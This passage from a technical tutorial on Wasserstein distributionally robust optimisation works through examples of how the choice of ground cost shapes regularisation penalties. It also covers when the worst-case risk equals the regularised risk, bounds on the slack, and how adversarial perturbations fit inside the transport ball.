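The radius of a transport ball sets the weight of the penalty, and the ground cost determines what the penalty measures. The ground cost specifies how to measure a change in the input, how much to add for a change in the label, and how quickly the cost grows with distance. Each of these choices affects which models are penalised most.

### The norm on the inputs

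With fixed labels, the penalty on a linear model with weights w is r · lip(L) · ‖w‖_*. The dual norm ‖w‖_* is the most that the prediction can change per unit of transportation cost, so it depends on the cost of moving several features at once.

Suppose there are two features and Nature can move a data point at a ground cost of at most 1. If the cost is the larger of the two changes (the ℓ∞ norm), Nature can change both features by 1. The prediction then changes by as much as the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm of w. If the cost is the sum of the two changes, Nature changes the prediction most by changing only the feature with the larger absolute weight, so the penalty depends only on that weight.

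| Cost of moving an input | Penalty norm | w = (2, 0) | w = (1.2, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two changes (ℓ∞) | Sum of absolute weights (ℓ1) | 2 | 2.4 |
| Euclidean distance | Euclidean length | 2 | 1.70 |
| Sum of the two changes (ℓ1) | Largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) | 2 | 1.2 |

If the two models have the same average training loss, a learner with the ℓ∞ cost picks (2, 0), and a learner with either of the other costs picks (1.2, 1.2). The ℓ∞ cost gives the ℓ1 penalty used in the Lasso. In terms of transport, this penalty guards against simultaneous errors in all the features, and a model that uses few features is exposed to few of those errors.

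The learner can also assign different transportation costs to different features. If changing feature j by one unit costs a_j, each unit of budget allows a change of 1/a_j, so w_j/a_j replaces w_j in the penalty. Under the ℓ∞ cost, raising a_2 from 1 to 4 lowers the penalty norm of (1.2, 1.2) from 2.4 to 1.5. The learner now prefers that model to (2, 0), whose norm is still 2. As a_j grows, the penalty on w_j approaches zero, which amounts to treating the feature as exact. As a_j approaches zero, the penalty on any non-zero w_j grows without limit, and the learner has to ignore the feature.

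Changing a feature's units has the same effect. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its values by 100 and divides its weight by 100, so the penalty on that feature falls by a factor of 100 unless the learner adjusts a_j. Practitioners often avoid this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training. In the original units, this sets a_j to one over the standard deviation, which amounts to assuming that plausible errors in a feature are proportional to its spread.

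### The cost of changing a label

In regression, a simple cost that allows labels to move is ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|, where κ is the price of changing the label by one unit. Nature spends its budget on whichever kind of move changes the prediction error faster, so the penalty becomes

r · lip(L) · max( ‖w‖_*, 1/κ ).

Setting the label cost κ to infinity recovers the standard penalty on the weights. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) chose an infinite label cost for this reason in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. Their first version assigned a finite cost to changes in both inputs and labels, so its penalty did not exactly match that of existing regression methods.

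Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object to what this choice implies. If labels cannot move, every distribution in the ball has the same label frequencies as the training data, so future labels can only take values already in the data. They call this a "counterintuitive probabilistic model" and conclude that classical regularisation implicitly assumes no uncertainty in the outputs, so they find finite values of κ more appealing.

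For regression with this additive cost, a finite κ makes less difference than the criticism suggests. Suppose training with an infinite label cost gives weights whose dual norm is at least 1/κ. The finite-cost penalty equals the infinite-cost penalty at those weights and is never lower elsewhere, so the same weights remain optimal. The solution can change only if the infinite-cost penalty would shrink the dual norm below 1/κ. In that range the finite-cost penalty is flat, so shrinking the weights further doesn't reduce it. Smaller weights give no protection against an error in y, which changes the prediction error by the same amount whatever the weights are.

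A finite label cost has a larger effect in classification, where κ is the price of flipping a label between +1 and −1. Let z = y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the model classifies the point correctly. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the worst-case risk is the lowest value of

λr + average over the training points of max( L(z), L(−z) − κλ )

over all prices λ ≥ lip(L) · ‖w‖_*. The second term inside the maximum is the loss after a flip, minus the charge for flipping.

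The hinge-loss example from the previous section had the classifier h(x) = 2x, three points labelled +1 at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and r = 0.1. With fixed labels, the worst-case risk was 0.4. Flipping the label of the point at 1.0 raises its loss from 0 to 3, while moving an input raises the loss by at most 2 per unit of distance. If κ = 1, flipping therefore raises the risk more per unit of budget. Nature flips the label on a probability mass of 0.1 at that point, which adds 0.3 to the average loss of 0.2 and gives a worst-case risk of 0.5. If κ is 1.5 or more, flipping raises the risk no more per unit of budget than moving does, and the worst-case risk stays at 0.4.

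Flipping a label does the most damage at the point the model classifies correctly with the greatest confidence. A finite κ, the ground cost of flipping a label, therefore penalises confident predictions, which is useful if some training labels may be wrong. The training problem is still convex for the usual losses, but the penalty depends on the data and is no longer a norm of the weights.

### Squared error needs squared distance

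The costs so far grow in proportion to distance, which rules out ordinary least squares. Suppose Nature again uses its whole budget to move a small fraction ε of the probability a distance r/ε. With W = ‖w‖_*, the squared error at the destination is roughly (Wr/ε)², so the expected loss rises by about W²r²/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Every model with non-zero weights therefore has infinite worst-case risk, and the robust Bayes rule is to ignore the inputs. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) prove in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* that the same happens when the cost is any power of distance below 2.

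Squared distance is the lowest power of distance that keeps the worst-case average loss finite. With a transport budget of r, a fraction ε of the probability mass can travel at most √(r/ε). The loss at the destination is then roughly W²r/ε, and its contribution to the average is about W²r, however small ε is. The duality theorem from the previous section gives the exact worst-case value.

Keep the labels fixed and let e be the prediction error at a training point. Moving the input a distance t changes the prediction by at most tW, so the highest loss that Nature can reach is (|e| + tW)². At price λ, the best loss net of the transport charge is

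f_λ = sup over t ≥ 0 of ( (|e| + tW)² − λt² ).

If λ is less than W², this grows without limit as t increases. If λ is greater than W², the best distance is t = |e|W/(λ − W²), and substituting it gives f_λ = e² · λ/(λ − W²). Let M be the mean squared error on the training data. Averaging over the training points turns the dual problem into

inf over λ > W² of ( λr + M · λ/(λ − W²) ).

Writing λ = W² + s, the objective becomes M + rW² + rs + MW²/s. The last two terms have their smallest sum at s = W√(M/r), where they add up to 2W√(rM). The worst-case risk is therefore

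M + 2W√(rM) + rW² = ( √M + √r · ‖w‖_* )².

Blanchet and colleagues derive this formula. Squaring preserves order among non-negative numbers, so the robust Bayes act minimises √M + √r · ‖w‖_*. The radius r now limits the mean squared distance, and √r replaces r as the penalty's coefficient.

For example, let two training points have errors of 1 and 7, so that M = 25, and let W = 2 and r = 0.25. The formula gives (5 + 0.5 × 2)² = 36. To maximise the loss, Nature moves each point in proportion to its error, as El Ghaoui and Lebret's adversary did, here by 0.1 and 0.7. The errors grow to 1.2 and 8.4, and the mean of their squares is 36. A distribution near the data therefore attains the worst case.

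With an ℓ∞ cost on inputs, the objective is √M plus √r times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. This is the square-root Lasso, which Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang proposed in 2011. Its main advantage is that one can set √r without knowing the noise variance. Doubling all the labels and weights doubles both terms, so the same √r balances them. In the ordinary Lasso, which adds the penalty to M itself, the first term would quadruple while the second doubled. Stefansson and colleagues show that this advantage holds for all powers of distance from 2 upwards.

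They also find that, for these powers, Nature never needs to split a training point. The worst-case risk of linear regression is therefore the highest average of (|e| + tW)² when each point moves as a whole and the average of t^p is at most r, where p is the power. Splitting doesn't help because the loss (|e| + tW)² is a concave function of the transport cost t^p, so sending pieces of a point different distances raises the loss no more than moving the whole point at the same total cost.

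### Slopes at the data and slopes elsewhere

The middle term of the squared-distance formula depends on how steep the loss is at the training points. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the input is 2ew, which has dual norm 2|e|W. The root mean square of this norm over the training points is 2W√M. For small r, the middle term dominates, so the penalty is approximately √r times this root mean square.

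The same holds for other smooth losses. Let the cost be the p-th power of distance with p greater than 1, and let δ = r^(1/p), so that δ is measured in units of distance. If Nature moves training point i a short distance t_i in the steepest direction, the loss there rises by about t_i · g_i, where g_i is the dual norm of the gradient. Nature must keep the average of t_i^p within δ^p. By Hölder's inequality, the largest possible average gain is

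δ · ( average of g_i^q )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For squared distance, q is 2 and the penalty is the root mean square of the gradient norms. As p grows, q approaches 1 and the penalty approaches the plain average of these norms. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) prove in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* that, under suitable conditions on the loss, this penalty is a first-order approximation of the worst-case risk and becomes exact as the radius shrinks. They note that deep-learning researchers had already used such penalties as a heuristic.

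The Lipschitz constant, by contrast, can depend on a slope far from any data. If a loss has Lipschitz constant λ relative to distance, moving a unit of probability a distance t raises the expected loss by at most λt and has transport cost t^p, so the increase per unit of transport cost is at most λ/t^(p−1). When p = 1, this bound is the same at every distance, so a remote steep region matters however small the budget is. When p is greater than 1, the bound falls with distance, so a small budget has the most effect when probability stays close to the data. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore requires the loss to approach its steepest slope at infinity for the Lipschitz penalty, and the gradient to change at a limited rate for the gradient penalty.

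The hinge loss max(0, 1 − 2x) shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the amount robustness adds to the average training loss for the two training sets in the previous section.

| Training points | δ | Added when cost is distance | Added when cost is squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.115 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0115 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
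| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |

With plain distance, the penalty is 2δ for both sets. With squared distance, the first set has gradient norms of 2, 0 and 0, whose root mean square is 1.155, so the penalty is 1.155δ. In the second set, all the gradients are zero, so the gradient penalty is too. The remaining penalty of 5δ² comes from moving some of the probability at 0.6 past the corner at 0.5.

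A learner who uses a small ball with squared distance as the ground cost may therefore accept a model that is flat at every training point and very steep between those points. This is reasonable if the learner is worried about small measurement errors, but not if future inputs may lie far from the training data. A learner who uses plain distance rejects such models, but also penalises steepness in places where data may never occur.

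The gradient penalty is only an approximation, so by itself it gives no guarantee at a fixed radius. A guarantee is available if the gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant G. Moving an input by v then raises the loss by at most ‖∇f‖_* · ‖v‖ + (G/2) · ‖v‖². Averaging this over a transport plan with squared-distance cost at most r gives

worst-case risk ≤ E_μ(f) + √r · ( E_μ(‖∇f‖_*²) )^(1/2) + Gr/2.

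The second term measures the loss's slope at the data, and the third bounds how much steeper the loss can become nearby. For squared error in linear regression, G is 2W² and the right-hand side equals the exact formula above. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) proves more general bounds, including for some costs that are not powers of a metric. These bounds penalise the sizes or Lipschitz constants of higher derivatives.

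### Costs that encode knowledge about the data

Most of the literature uses powers of a norm as the ground cost, but Shafiee and colleagues point out that a more general cost lets the decision-maker build prior information into the uncertainty set. An infinite cost for leaving a permitted region keeps probability inside it. A high cost for moving probability from any data point to a particular outcome ensures that the outcome has low probability under every distribution in the ball.

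The cost can also come from data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a systematic method by Blanchet and co-authors for choosing the metric when the cost is squared distance. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025), Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi build a cost from a causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes and its own independent term. They aim for individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly.

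In their example, gender affects education, and both affect income:

education = gender + u₁, income = gender + 2 · education + u₂.

Here gender is 0 or 1, and u₁ and u₂ stand for a person's own characteristics. Suppose we measure the difference between two people by adding their differences in education and income. Raising u₁ by 0.05 raises education by 0.05 and income by 0.1, so the measured difference is 0.15, three times the change in u₁. Switching a person's gender while holding u₁ and u₂ fixed changes education by 1 and income by 3, for a difference of 4. By this measure, two people with the same u₁ and u₂ but different genders are very dissimilar.

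Ehyaei and colleagues instead define the cost as the distance between the values of u₁ and u₂. Changing a person's gender and adjusting education and income to match is then free, and changing the label is infinitely expensive. Let a linear model have weights w_G, w_E and w_I on gender, education and income. Raising u₁ by one unit changes the prediction by w_E + 2w_I, and raising u₂ by one unit changes it by w_I. When the cost is the distance itself and the loss L approaches its steepest slope at infinity, the worst-case risk is

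average over the training points of the higher loss under either gender + r · lip(L) · ‖(w_E + 2w_I, w_I)‖_*.

With an ℓ∞ cost on (u₁, u₂), a weight of 1 on education alone has a penalty norm of 1, while a weight of 1 on income alone has a penalty norm of 3, because income also carries the effect of education. The first term accounts for gender by using the worse of the predictions for the two genders in the average loss. A model that uses only income, with weight 1, changes its prediction by 3 when a person's gender changes, even though gender is not an input. If a protected attribute could take unboundedly large values, free movement along it would make the risk infinite unless its total effect on the prediction, here w_G + w_E + 3w_I, were zero, so the zero cost would impose a constraint instead of a penalty. For nonlinear causal models and powers of at least 2, there is a first-order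 formula with a gradient penalty in place of the norm of the weights.

In practice, the causal equations are usually unknown, so the learner must estimate the cost. Ehyaei and colleagues bound the resulting drop in performance for a fixed radius, assuming bounded features, a bounded Lipschitz loss and causal equations with additive noise. If the error in the estimated distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−η), it adds a term of the same order to the bound. The other terms shrink in proportion to N^(−1/2), so estimating the cost does not slow the overall rate if η is at least one half.

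They tested the method with logistic regression on synthetic data and two real datasets, Adult and COMPAS, after fitting linear causal models to the real ones. They measured unfairness as the share of people for whom someone within a small distance receives a different prediction. Across 100 random seeds, their method had a lower share than ordinary training, adversarial training and another published method, with slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training. This measure uses a notion of similarity like the one used in training, so the comparison cannot show whether the fitted causal models identify the right people as similar.

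## Where the equality fails

The worst-case risk equals the regularised risk when the loss is convex and Nature can move probability any distance. If either condition fails, the Lipschitz penalty can be larger than any increase in expected loss that Nature can cause.

### Sending probability to infinity

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give an explicit sequence of distributions that approaches the worst case for linear regression with a convex Lipschitz loss L. Nature picks one of the N training points and moves a share γ of its probability a distance rN/γ, in the direction that changes the prediction error fastest, towards the side where L is steepest. The probability moved is γ/N, so the transportation cost is r for every γ. As γ shrinks to zero, the increase in expected loss approaches the full penalty, whichever point Nature picks.

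Take the loss f(x) = max(0, 1 − 2x) again, with training points at 1, 1.5 and 2 and r = 0.1. All three training losses are zero and the Lipschitz constant is 2, so the regularised risk is 0.2. Suppose Nature moves a probability m of at most 0.2 from the point at 1 a distance 0.1/m to the left. The loss there is 0.2/m − 1, so the expected loss is 0.2 − m.

| Probability moved | Destination | Loss there | Expected loss |
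|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | −9 | 19 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | −99 | 199 | 0.199 |

The expected loss never reaches 0.2, because every journey has to cross the flat stretch between 1 and 0.5.

*A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) proves in general that, for a convex loss, no worst-case distribution exists if the slope at every training point is below the maximum. Moving mass from such a point raises the loss by strictly less than the maximum slope times the distance moved, so every transport plan raises the expected loss by less than the penalty. Conversely, if the loss has its maximum slope at some training point, convexity keeps it at that slope along the ray in the steepest direction, and Nature attains the worst case by moving that point along the ray. For convex losses on ℝ^d, a worst-case distribution therefore exists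 exactly when the loss has its maximum slope at one or more training points.

No worst-case distribution exists here, even though the ball contains the limit of the distributions in the table. As m shrinks, they converge to μ, which has an expected loss of zero. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the ball always contains such limits when the ground cost is a norm, or a power of one, and μ has the corresponding finite moment. The expected loss drops at the limit because the loss of the escaping piece grows as fast as its probability shrinks. If the loss is upper semicontinuous and bounded above, no such drop can occur, and a worst-case distribution always exists.

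In classification with a finite label cost, Nature can sometimes reach the worst case by flipping labels alone, without any remote outcomes.

### When a worst-case distribution exists

Whether Nature gains by moving probability to remote outcomes depends on how fast the loss grows compared with the ground cost. If the ground cost of moving to distance t is c(t) per unit of probability, Nature can move probability r/c(t) there with a budget of r, which adds roughly r · f(t)/c(t) to the expected loss.

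If the loss grows faster than the transportation cost, the worst-case risk is infinite, as with squared error when the cost is plain distance.

If the loss grows more slowly than the transportation cost, moving probability to remote outcomes adds almost nothing to the expected loss, and Nature can raise it more by moving probability to nearby outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues prove that a worst-case distribution exists if the inputs have a bounded range or the cost grows faster than linearly with distance. Their result covers discrete reference distributions and losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, such as the hinge loss. These losses grow at most linearly, so any cost that grows faster than linearly also grows faster than the loss.

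In the remaining case, the loss grows at the same rate as the cost, and even a faster-growing cost such as squared distance does not guarantee that a worst-case distribution exists. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that one may not exist for convex losses that grow quadratically. In a simple example, all the data are at 0, the cost is squared distance and the loss is max(0, |x| − 1)². This loss is below x² everywhere except at 0, so the expected loss is always less than r. But moving probability r/t² to t gives an expected loss of r(1 − 1/t)², which approaches r as t grows.

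Gao and Kleywegt show in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) that a worst-case distribution exists if the optimal dual variable λ exceeds the growth rate of the loss at infinity, measured per unit of transport cost. If the two are equal, existence depends on the data. In the hinge-loss example, λ and the growth rate are both 2, and a worst-case distribution exists for training points at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 but not for points at 1, 1.5 and 2.

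When a worst-case distribution exists for N training points, Gao and Kleywegt prove that at least one such distribution has at most N + 1 points, so at most one training point has to be split. Earlier results needed N + 3 points and then N + 2. N points are not always enough. In an example from the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the only training point is at 0, and the loss is zero up to a distance of 1 and rises linearly to 1 at a distance of 2. For r below 2, moving probability r/2 to the point 2 gives an expected loss of r/2. Moving the whole training point a distance r gives max(0, r − 1), which is smaller.

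### Inputs with a limited range

Suppose the inputs in the hinge-loss example must stay in [0, 2], so that the ball contains only distributions on this interval. Nature can then no longer move probability over long distances. Its best move is from 1 to 0, which raises the loss by 1 over a distance of 1. With r = 0.1, it can move a probability of 0.1 over this distance, so the worst-case risk is 0.1. The regularised risk is still 0.2, so the slack is half of the penalty, even though the loss is convex.

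In their 2020 preprint, Cranko and colleagues suggested computing the Lipschitz constant on a limited region when only that region matters. This can lower the penalty. The upper bound remains valid if Nature must also stay in the region, because the proof uses only pairs of permitted outcomes. But it doesn't restore the equality. Here the loss has a slope of 2 between 0 and 0.5, so its Lipschitz constant on [0, 2] is still 2.

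To see how much room the equality needs, let the inputs range from −B to 2. Moving from 1 to −B raises the loss by 1 + 2B over a distance of 1 + B, so the worst-case risk is

0.1 · ( 2 − 1/(1 + B) ).

This comes within 5% of the regularised risk only when B is at least 9. To get that close, Nature must be able to move probability a distance of 10, although the data span an interval of length 1.

Much less room is enough if some of the data lie on the steep part of the loss. With training points at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, Nature can move the first point to 0, and the loss rises with slope 2 the whole way. This move has a transportation cost of 0.2/3, or about 0.067, so the equality holds for r up to that value, even on [0, 2]. At r = 0.1, Nature uses the rest of its budget to move probability from 0.6 to 0, which raises the loss less per unit of distance. The worst-case risk is then 0.389, while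 the regularised risk is 0.4.

Many kinds of data have limits like these. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues mention pixel intensities, which lie in a known interval, and blood glucose levels, which cannot be negative. They also show how to account for the limits exactly when the loss is piecewise linear. For the hinge loss above with x ≥ 0 and fixed labels, the worst-case risk is the smallest value of

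λr + average over the training points of max( 0, 1 − 2x_i + p_i · x_i ),

where each p_i ≥ 0 must satisfy |2 − p_i| ≤ λ. Raising p_i lets the learner use a lower price λ, but adds p_i times the point's distance from the boundary to its loss. Setting every p_i to zero forces λ up to 2 and gives the Lipschitz penalty. With every p_i and λ equal to 1, the terms 1 − x_i are 0, −0.5 and −1, so the average is zero and the total is 0.1, the exact worst-case risk.

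The problem remains convex when the learner also optimises the weights. However, it has extra variables for each training point, and its penalty is no longer a norm of the weights. Logistic regression is harder because its loss is not piecewise linear. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the problem with bounded inputs as intractable in general, but Luo and Mehrotra developed a decomposition algorithm for it.

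### A loss with a peak

Without convexity, the equality can fail even when the inputs are unrestricted. Let f(x) = 1 − 4x² on [−½, ½] and zero elsewhere. Cranko and colleagues use losses of this shape as an example. Let μ be uniform on [−½, ½], let the transportation cost be distance, and let r = ¼.

The average loss under μ is 2/3. The loss is steepest at the ends of the interval, where its absolute slope is 4, so the penalty is ¼ × 4 = 1 and the regularised risk is 5/3. But the loss never exceeds 1, so neither can its expectation under any distribution. Moving all the probability to the peak at 0 attains this bound, with a transportation cost of exactly ¼, the average distance from 0 under μ. The worst-case risk is therefore 1, and the slack is 2/3.

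The slack shrinks faster than the penalty as the radius r falls. With a smaller budget, Nature's best plan is to pull in the outermost points, where the loss is steepest. It moves every point farther than some distance m from the centre to the nearer of m and −m, at a transportation cost of (½ − m)². Setting this cost equal to r and integrating the change in loss gives an increase in expected loss of 4r − (16/3) · r^(3/2) for r up to ¼. The penalty is 4r, so the slack is (16/3) · r^(3/2).

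| r | Penalty | Actual increase | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.333 | 3.667 |

The penalty is accurate for small r because μ has probability right up to the steepest part of the loss. If all the data were instead at the peak, Nature couldn't raise the loss at all, and the slack would be the whole penalty for every r. If all the data were at 0.6, where the loss is zero, Nature's most efficient move would be to about 0.27, which raises the loss by 2.15 per unit of distance. The actual increase would then be about 54% of the penalty for r up to 0.33.

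### A bound from the convex envelope

Computing the slack directly requires the worst-case risk, which the learner hoped to avoid computing. Cranko and colleagues instead bound the slack by measuring how far the loss is from being convex. Their measure uses the convex envelope of f, written co f, which is the greatest closed convex function that lies nowhere above f. Its value at x is the lowest average loss that one can achieve or approach by dividing a unit of probability among several points whose average is x. For the loss with a peak, dividing the probability at 0 equally between −½ and ½ lowers the average loss from 1 to 0.

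The bound is

slack ≤ r · lip(f) − max( 0, r · lip(co f) − E_μ(f − co f) ).

If f is convex, it equals its envelope and the right-hand side is zero. Otherwise, the bound is small only if the envelope is nearly as steep as the loss and the average gap between them is small.

When the cost is a norm, the bound follows from two observations. First, μ is itself in the ball, so the worst-case risk is at least E_μ(f) and the slack is at most the whole penalty. Second, f is never below its envelope, so the worst-case risk of f is at least that of co f. The envelope is convex, so the equality gives its worst-case risk as E_μ(co f) + r · lip(co f). Subtracting this from the regularised risk of f gives

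slack ≤ r · lip(f) − r · lip(co f) + E_μ(f − co f),

and the smaller of the two limits is the published bound. Cranko and colleagues prove it through the dual problem, replacing f with its envelope in the search for the best destination.

They point out that two theorems in the 2019 tutorial imply a similar bound, which uses the largest gap between f and its envelope, written ρ(f), instead of the average gap. For the loss with a peak and r = ¼, this bound limits the slack to 2, while the published bound limits it to 1.

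But a limit of 1 is also uninformative, because it is the whole penalty. The same happens for every non-negative loss that is bounded above on the whole space. A convex function that rises along a ray keeps rising at least as fast, so a convex function that is bounded above on the whole space must be constant. The envelope of such a loss therefore has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and the bound reduces to the first observation, which doesn't involve the envelope.

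Some unbounded losses also have constant envelopes. For example, the function min(|x₁|, |x₂|) grows without limit along the diagonals but is zero on both axes. Every point in the plane is the midpoint between a point on one axis and a point on the other, so the envelope is zero everywhere.

The envelope is also difficult to compute. Cranko and colleagues note that one can estimate ρ(f) "in principle" by searching over sets of d + 1 points in d dimensions. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, this is a non-convex search over sets of 785 images, or about 615,000 numbers.

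### Tighter bounds on the slack

Any distribution in the ball gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and so an upper bound on the slack. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) constructs a lower bound by giving each training point its own budget of r. The average transportation cost is then at most r, so the combined distribution is in the ball.

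The same idea works for the uniform distribution in the example with a peak. With r = ¼, points within ¼ of the centre can reach the peak, and the others can move ¼ closer to it. The resulting average loss is 23/24, or about 0.96, so the slack is at most 0.71. The true slack is 0.67, and the envelope bound is 1.

The duality theorem also gives a better bound from the envelope itself. For a convex loss, the value of the best destination is infinite at every price below the Lipschitz constant. Since f is at least as large as co f, its own best destination has infinite value at every price below lip(co f). The optimal price is therefore at least lip(co f), and because f_λ is never below f, the worst-case risk is at least E_μ(f) + r · lip(co f). This gives

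slack ≤ r · ( lip(f) − lip(co f) ),

without the average gap that appears in the published bound.

The two bounds differ for the loss f(x) = | |x| − 1 |, which is zero at −1 and 1 and rises to 1 at 0. Its convex envelope is zero between −1 and 1 and equals f elsewhere, so both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The new bound shows that the slack is zero for every reference distribution and radius, even though the loss is not convex. If all the data lie at 0 and r = ½, the published bound guarantees only that the slack is at most ½.

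Even where the envelope is flat, Nature can raise the expected loss by almost r times the growth rate of f at infinity in its steepest direction, by moving a vanishing probability far enough. For min(|x₁|, |x₂|) with Euclidean distance, the growth rate along a diagonal is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. The slack is therefore at most (1 − 1/√2)r, or about 0.29r, with equality when all the data lie at the origin. The envelope bound on the slack is r.

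The slack is zero if the growth rate at infinity equals the Lipschitz constant. Gao (2020) required this condition for the Lipschitz penalty. Convexity guarantees it on an unbounded space, but some nonconvex shapes, including the two valleys, also satisfy it.

### The claim that the envelope bound is tight

Cranko and colleagues write that they are the first to characterise the slack tightly. They base this on a proposition about reference distributions that lie in some region X₀, where f attains its maximum over X₀. According to the proposition, the largest slack among these distributions is

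r · lip(f) − max( 0, r · lip(co f) − ρ(f) ).

They add that it applies to any compact region of ℝ^d, such as the set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a reference distribution with all its mass at a point x₀ that maximises f over X₀. It gives the worst-case risk over the ball around this distribution as f(x₀), which would make the slack equal to the whole penalty.

This step fails for f(x) = |x| on the region from −1 to 1, with x₀ = 1. The reference distribution must lie in the region, but the ball also contains distributions outside it. Moving all the probability from 1 to 1 + r gives an expected loss of 1 + r. The slack is therefore zero, as it must be for a convex loss, whereas the proof would make it r. The formula in the proposition gives zero here, but the proof doesn't establish the formula.

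The step is valid if x₀ is a maximum over the whole space, as in the example with a peak. But then the loss is bounded above, so if it is also non-negative, the envelope is constant and the formula reduces to r · lip(f). The proposition shows that the slack in this case can equal the whole penalty, and that it does when all the data lie at the outcome with the highest loss. This reference distribution is unusual, because a trained model usually has low losses on its training data.

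For other losses, the formula can be wrong. For the two-valley loss, with the region from −2 to 2 and r = ½, it gives a largest slack of ½, but the slack is zero for every reference distribution. For instance, if all the data are at 0, where the loss is 1, moving a small probability q to the point 1/(2q) gives an expected loss of 1.5 − 2q. This approaches the regularised risk of 1.5 as q shrinks to 0.

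Confining Nature to the region as well would repair one half of the proof but break the other. The worst-case risk for |x| with all the data at 1 would then be 1, and the slack would be r, as the proof requires. But the envelope bound would fail, because it gives zero slack for every convex loss by assuming that probability mass can move any distance. Pixel values are bounded, so for images even a convex loss can have a slack equal to its whole penalty.

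### Consequences for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its input, so the regularised risk can only be relied on as an upper bound on the worst-case risk. A low regularised risk guarantees a low worst-case risk, but a high one does not show that the network is fragile, because the penalty may be much larger than the increase in risk that the uncertainty set allows.

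The slack appears small in a simulation by Cranko and colleagues. They generated 100 random functions, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images of handwritten digits, with weights between −2 and 2. For each function, they compared the regularised risk with the average loss after a search for the most harmful small change to each image. That average cannot exceed the worst-case risk, so the slack is at most the regularised risk minus the average. The two values were close, both for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3 and for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

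The envelope bound can't explain this result, because a finite sum of Gaussian bumps is bounded and its envelope is therefore constant. The functions had random weights, so the simulation provides little evidence about trained networks. The authors also estimated the Lipschitz constants with a numerical search for the steepest gradient. Such a search can stop at a local maximum, which would underestimate the regularised risk and hence the gap.

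Slack also affects which model the learner chooses. Suppose one model has the peaked loss and another has a constant loss of 1.2, with μ uniform and r = ¼ as before. The regularised risks are 1.67 and 1.2, so a learner who trains with the penalty picks the model with constant loss. The worst-case risks are 1 and 1.2, so the robust Bayes act is the model with the peaked loss.

The chosen model's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest possible one by at most the slack of the robust Bayes act, because its worst-case risk is at most its regularised risk, which is at most the regularised risk of the robust Bayes act. In this example, the excess is 0.2 and the slack is 0.67. For a neural network, the learner rarely knows this slack, so training with the penalty minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk, but the learner can rarely tell how close the result is to the robust Bayes act.

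## How adversarial perturbations fit inside the transport ball

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem when they found that a neural network may classify an image differently after someone adds noise too faint to see. In the usual formal version, an adversary may shift every input by up to r but may not change its label. The adversarial risk is the average loss after the worst such shifts:

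E_μ( sup over shifts v with ‖v‖ ≤ r of f(x + v, y) ).

Adversarial training fits the model by minimising this quantity. For a neural network, finding the worst shift exactly is usually too hard, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent. This method takes small steps that raise the loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

### Shifted data as a distribution in the ball

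Suppose the adversary has picked the worst permitted shift for every input. The shifted data have a distribution of their own, and sending each point to its new position is a transport plan from μ to that distribution. No point moves farther than r, so the average distance is at most r and the shifted distribution lies in the transport ball. (If no shift attains the supremum, shifts that come arbitrarily close will do.) Adding the upper bound on the worst-case risk gives

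adversarial risk ≤ worst-case risk ≤ regularised risk.

Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), proved the first inequality for Wasserstein distances of every order. Cranko and colleagues gave a version for separable Banach spaces in 2018.

A low regularised risk guarantees a low adversarial risk, because shifting an input by a distance r can raise the loss by at most r times the loss's Lipschitz constant. This argument doesn't require the transport ball. But the ball also contains many distributions that the adversary cannot produce, and the same penalty limits the increase in risk under those too.

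### A limit for each point or a shared budget

The adversary can move each point by at most r. Nature only has to keep the average movement within r, so it can move some points further than r where that increases the loss most, provided it moves others less.

Suppose a model correctly classifies five images, whose distances to the nearest misclassified input are 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. Let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let r = 0.1. The adversary can turn only the first image into an error, so the adversarial risk is 1/5 = 0.2. Nature can move the five images a total distance of 5r = 0.5. Turning the first three into errors uses 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 is enough to move a quarter of the fourth image's probability, so the worst-case risk is 3.25/5 = 0.65.

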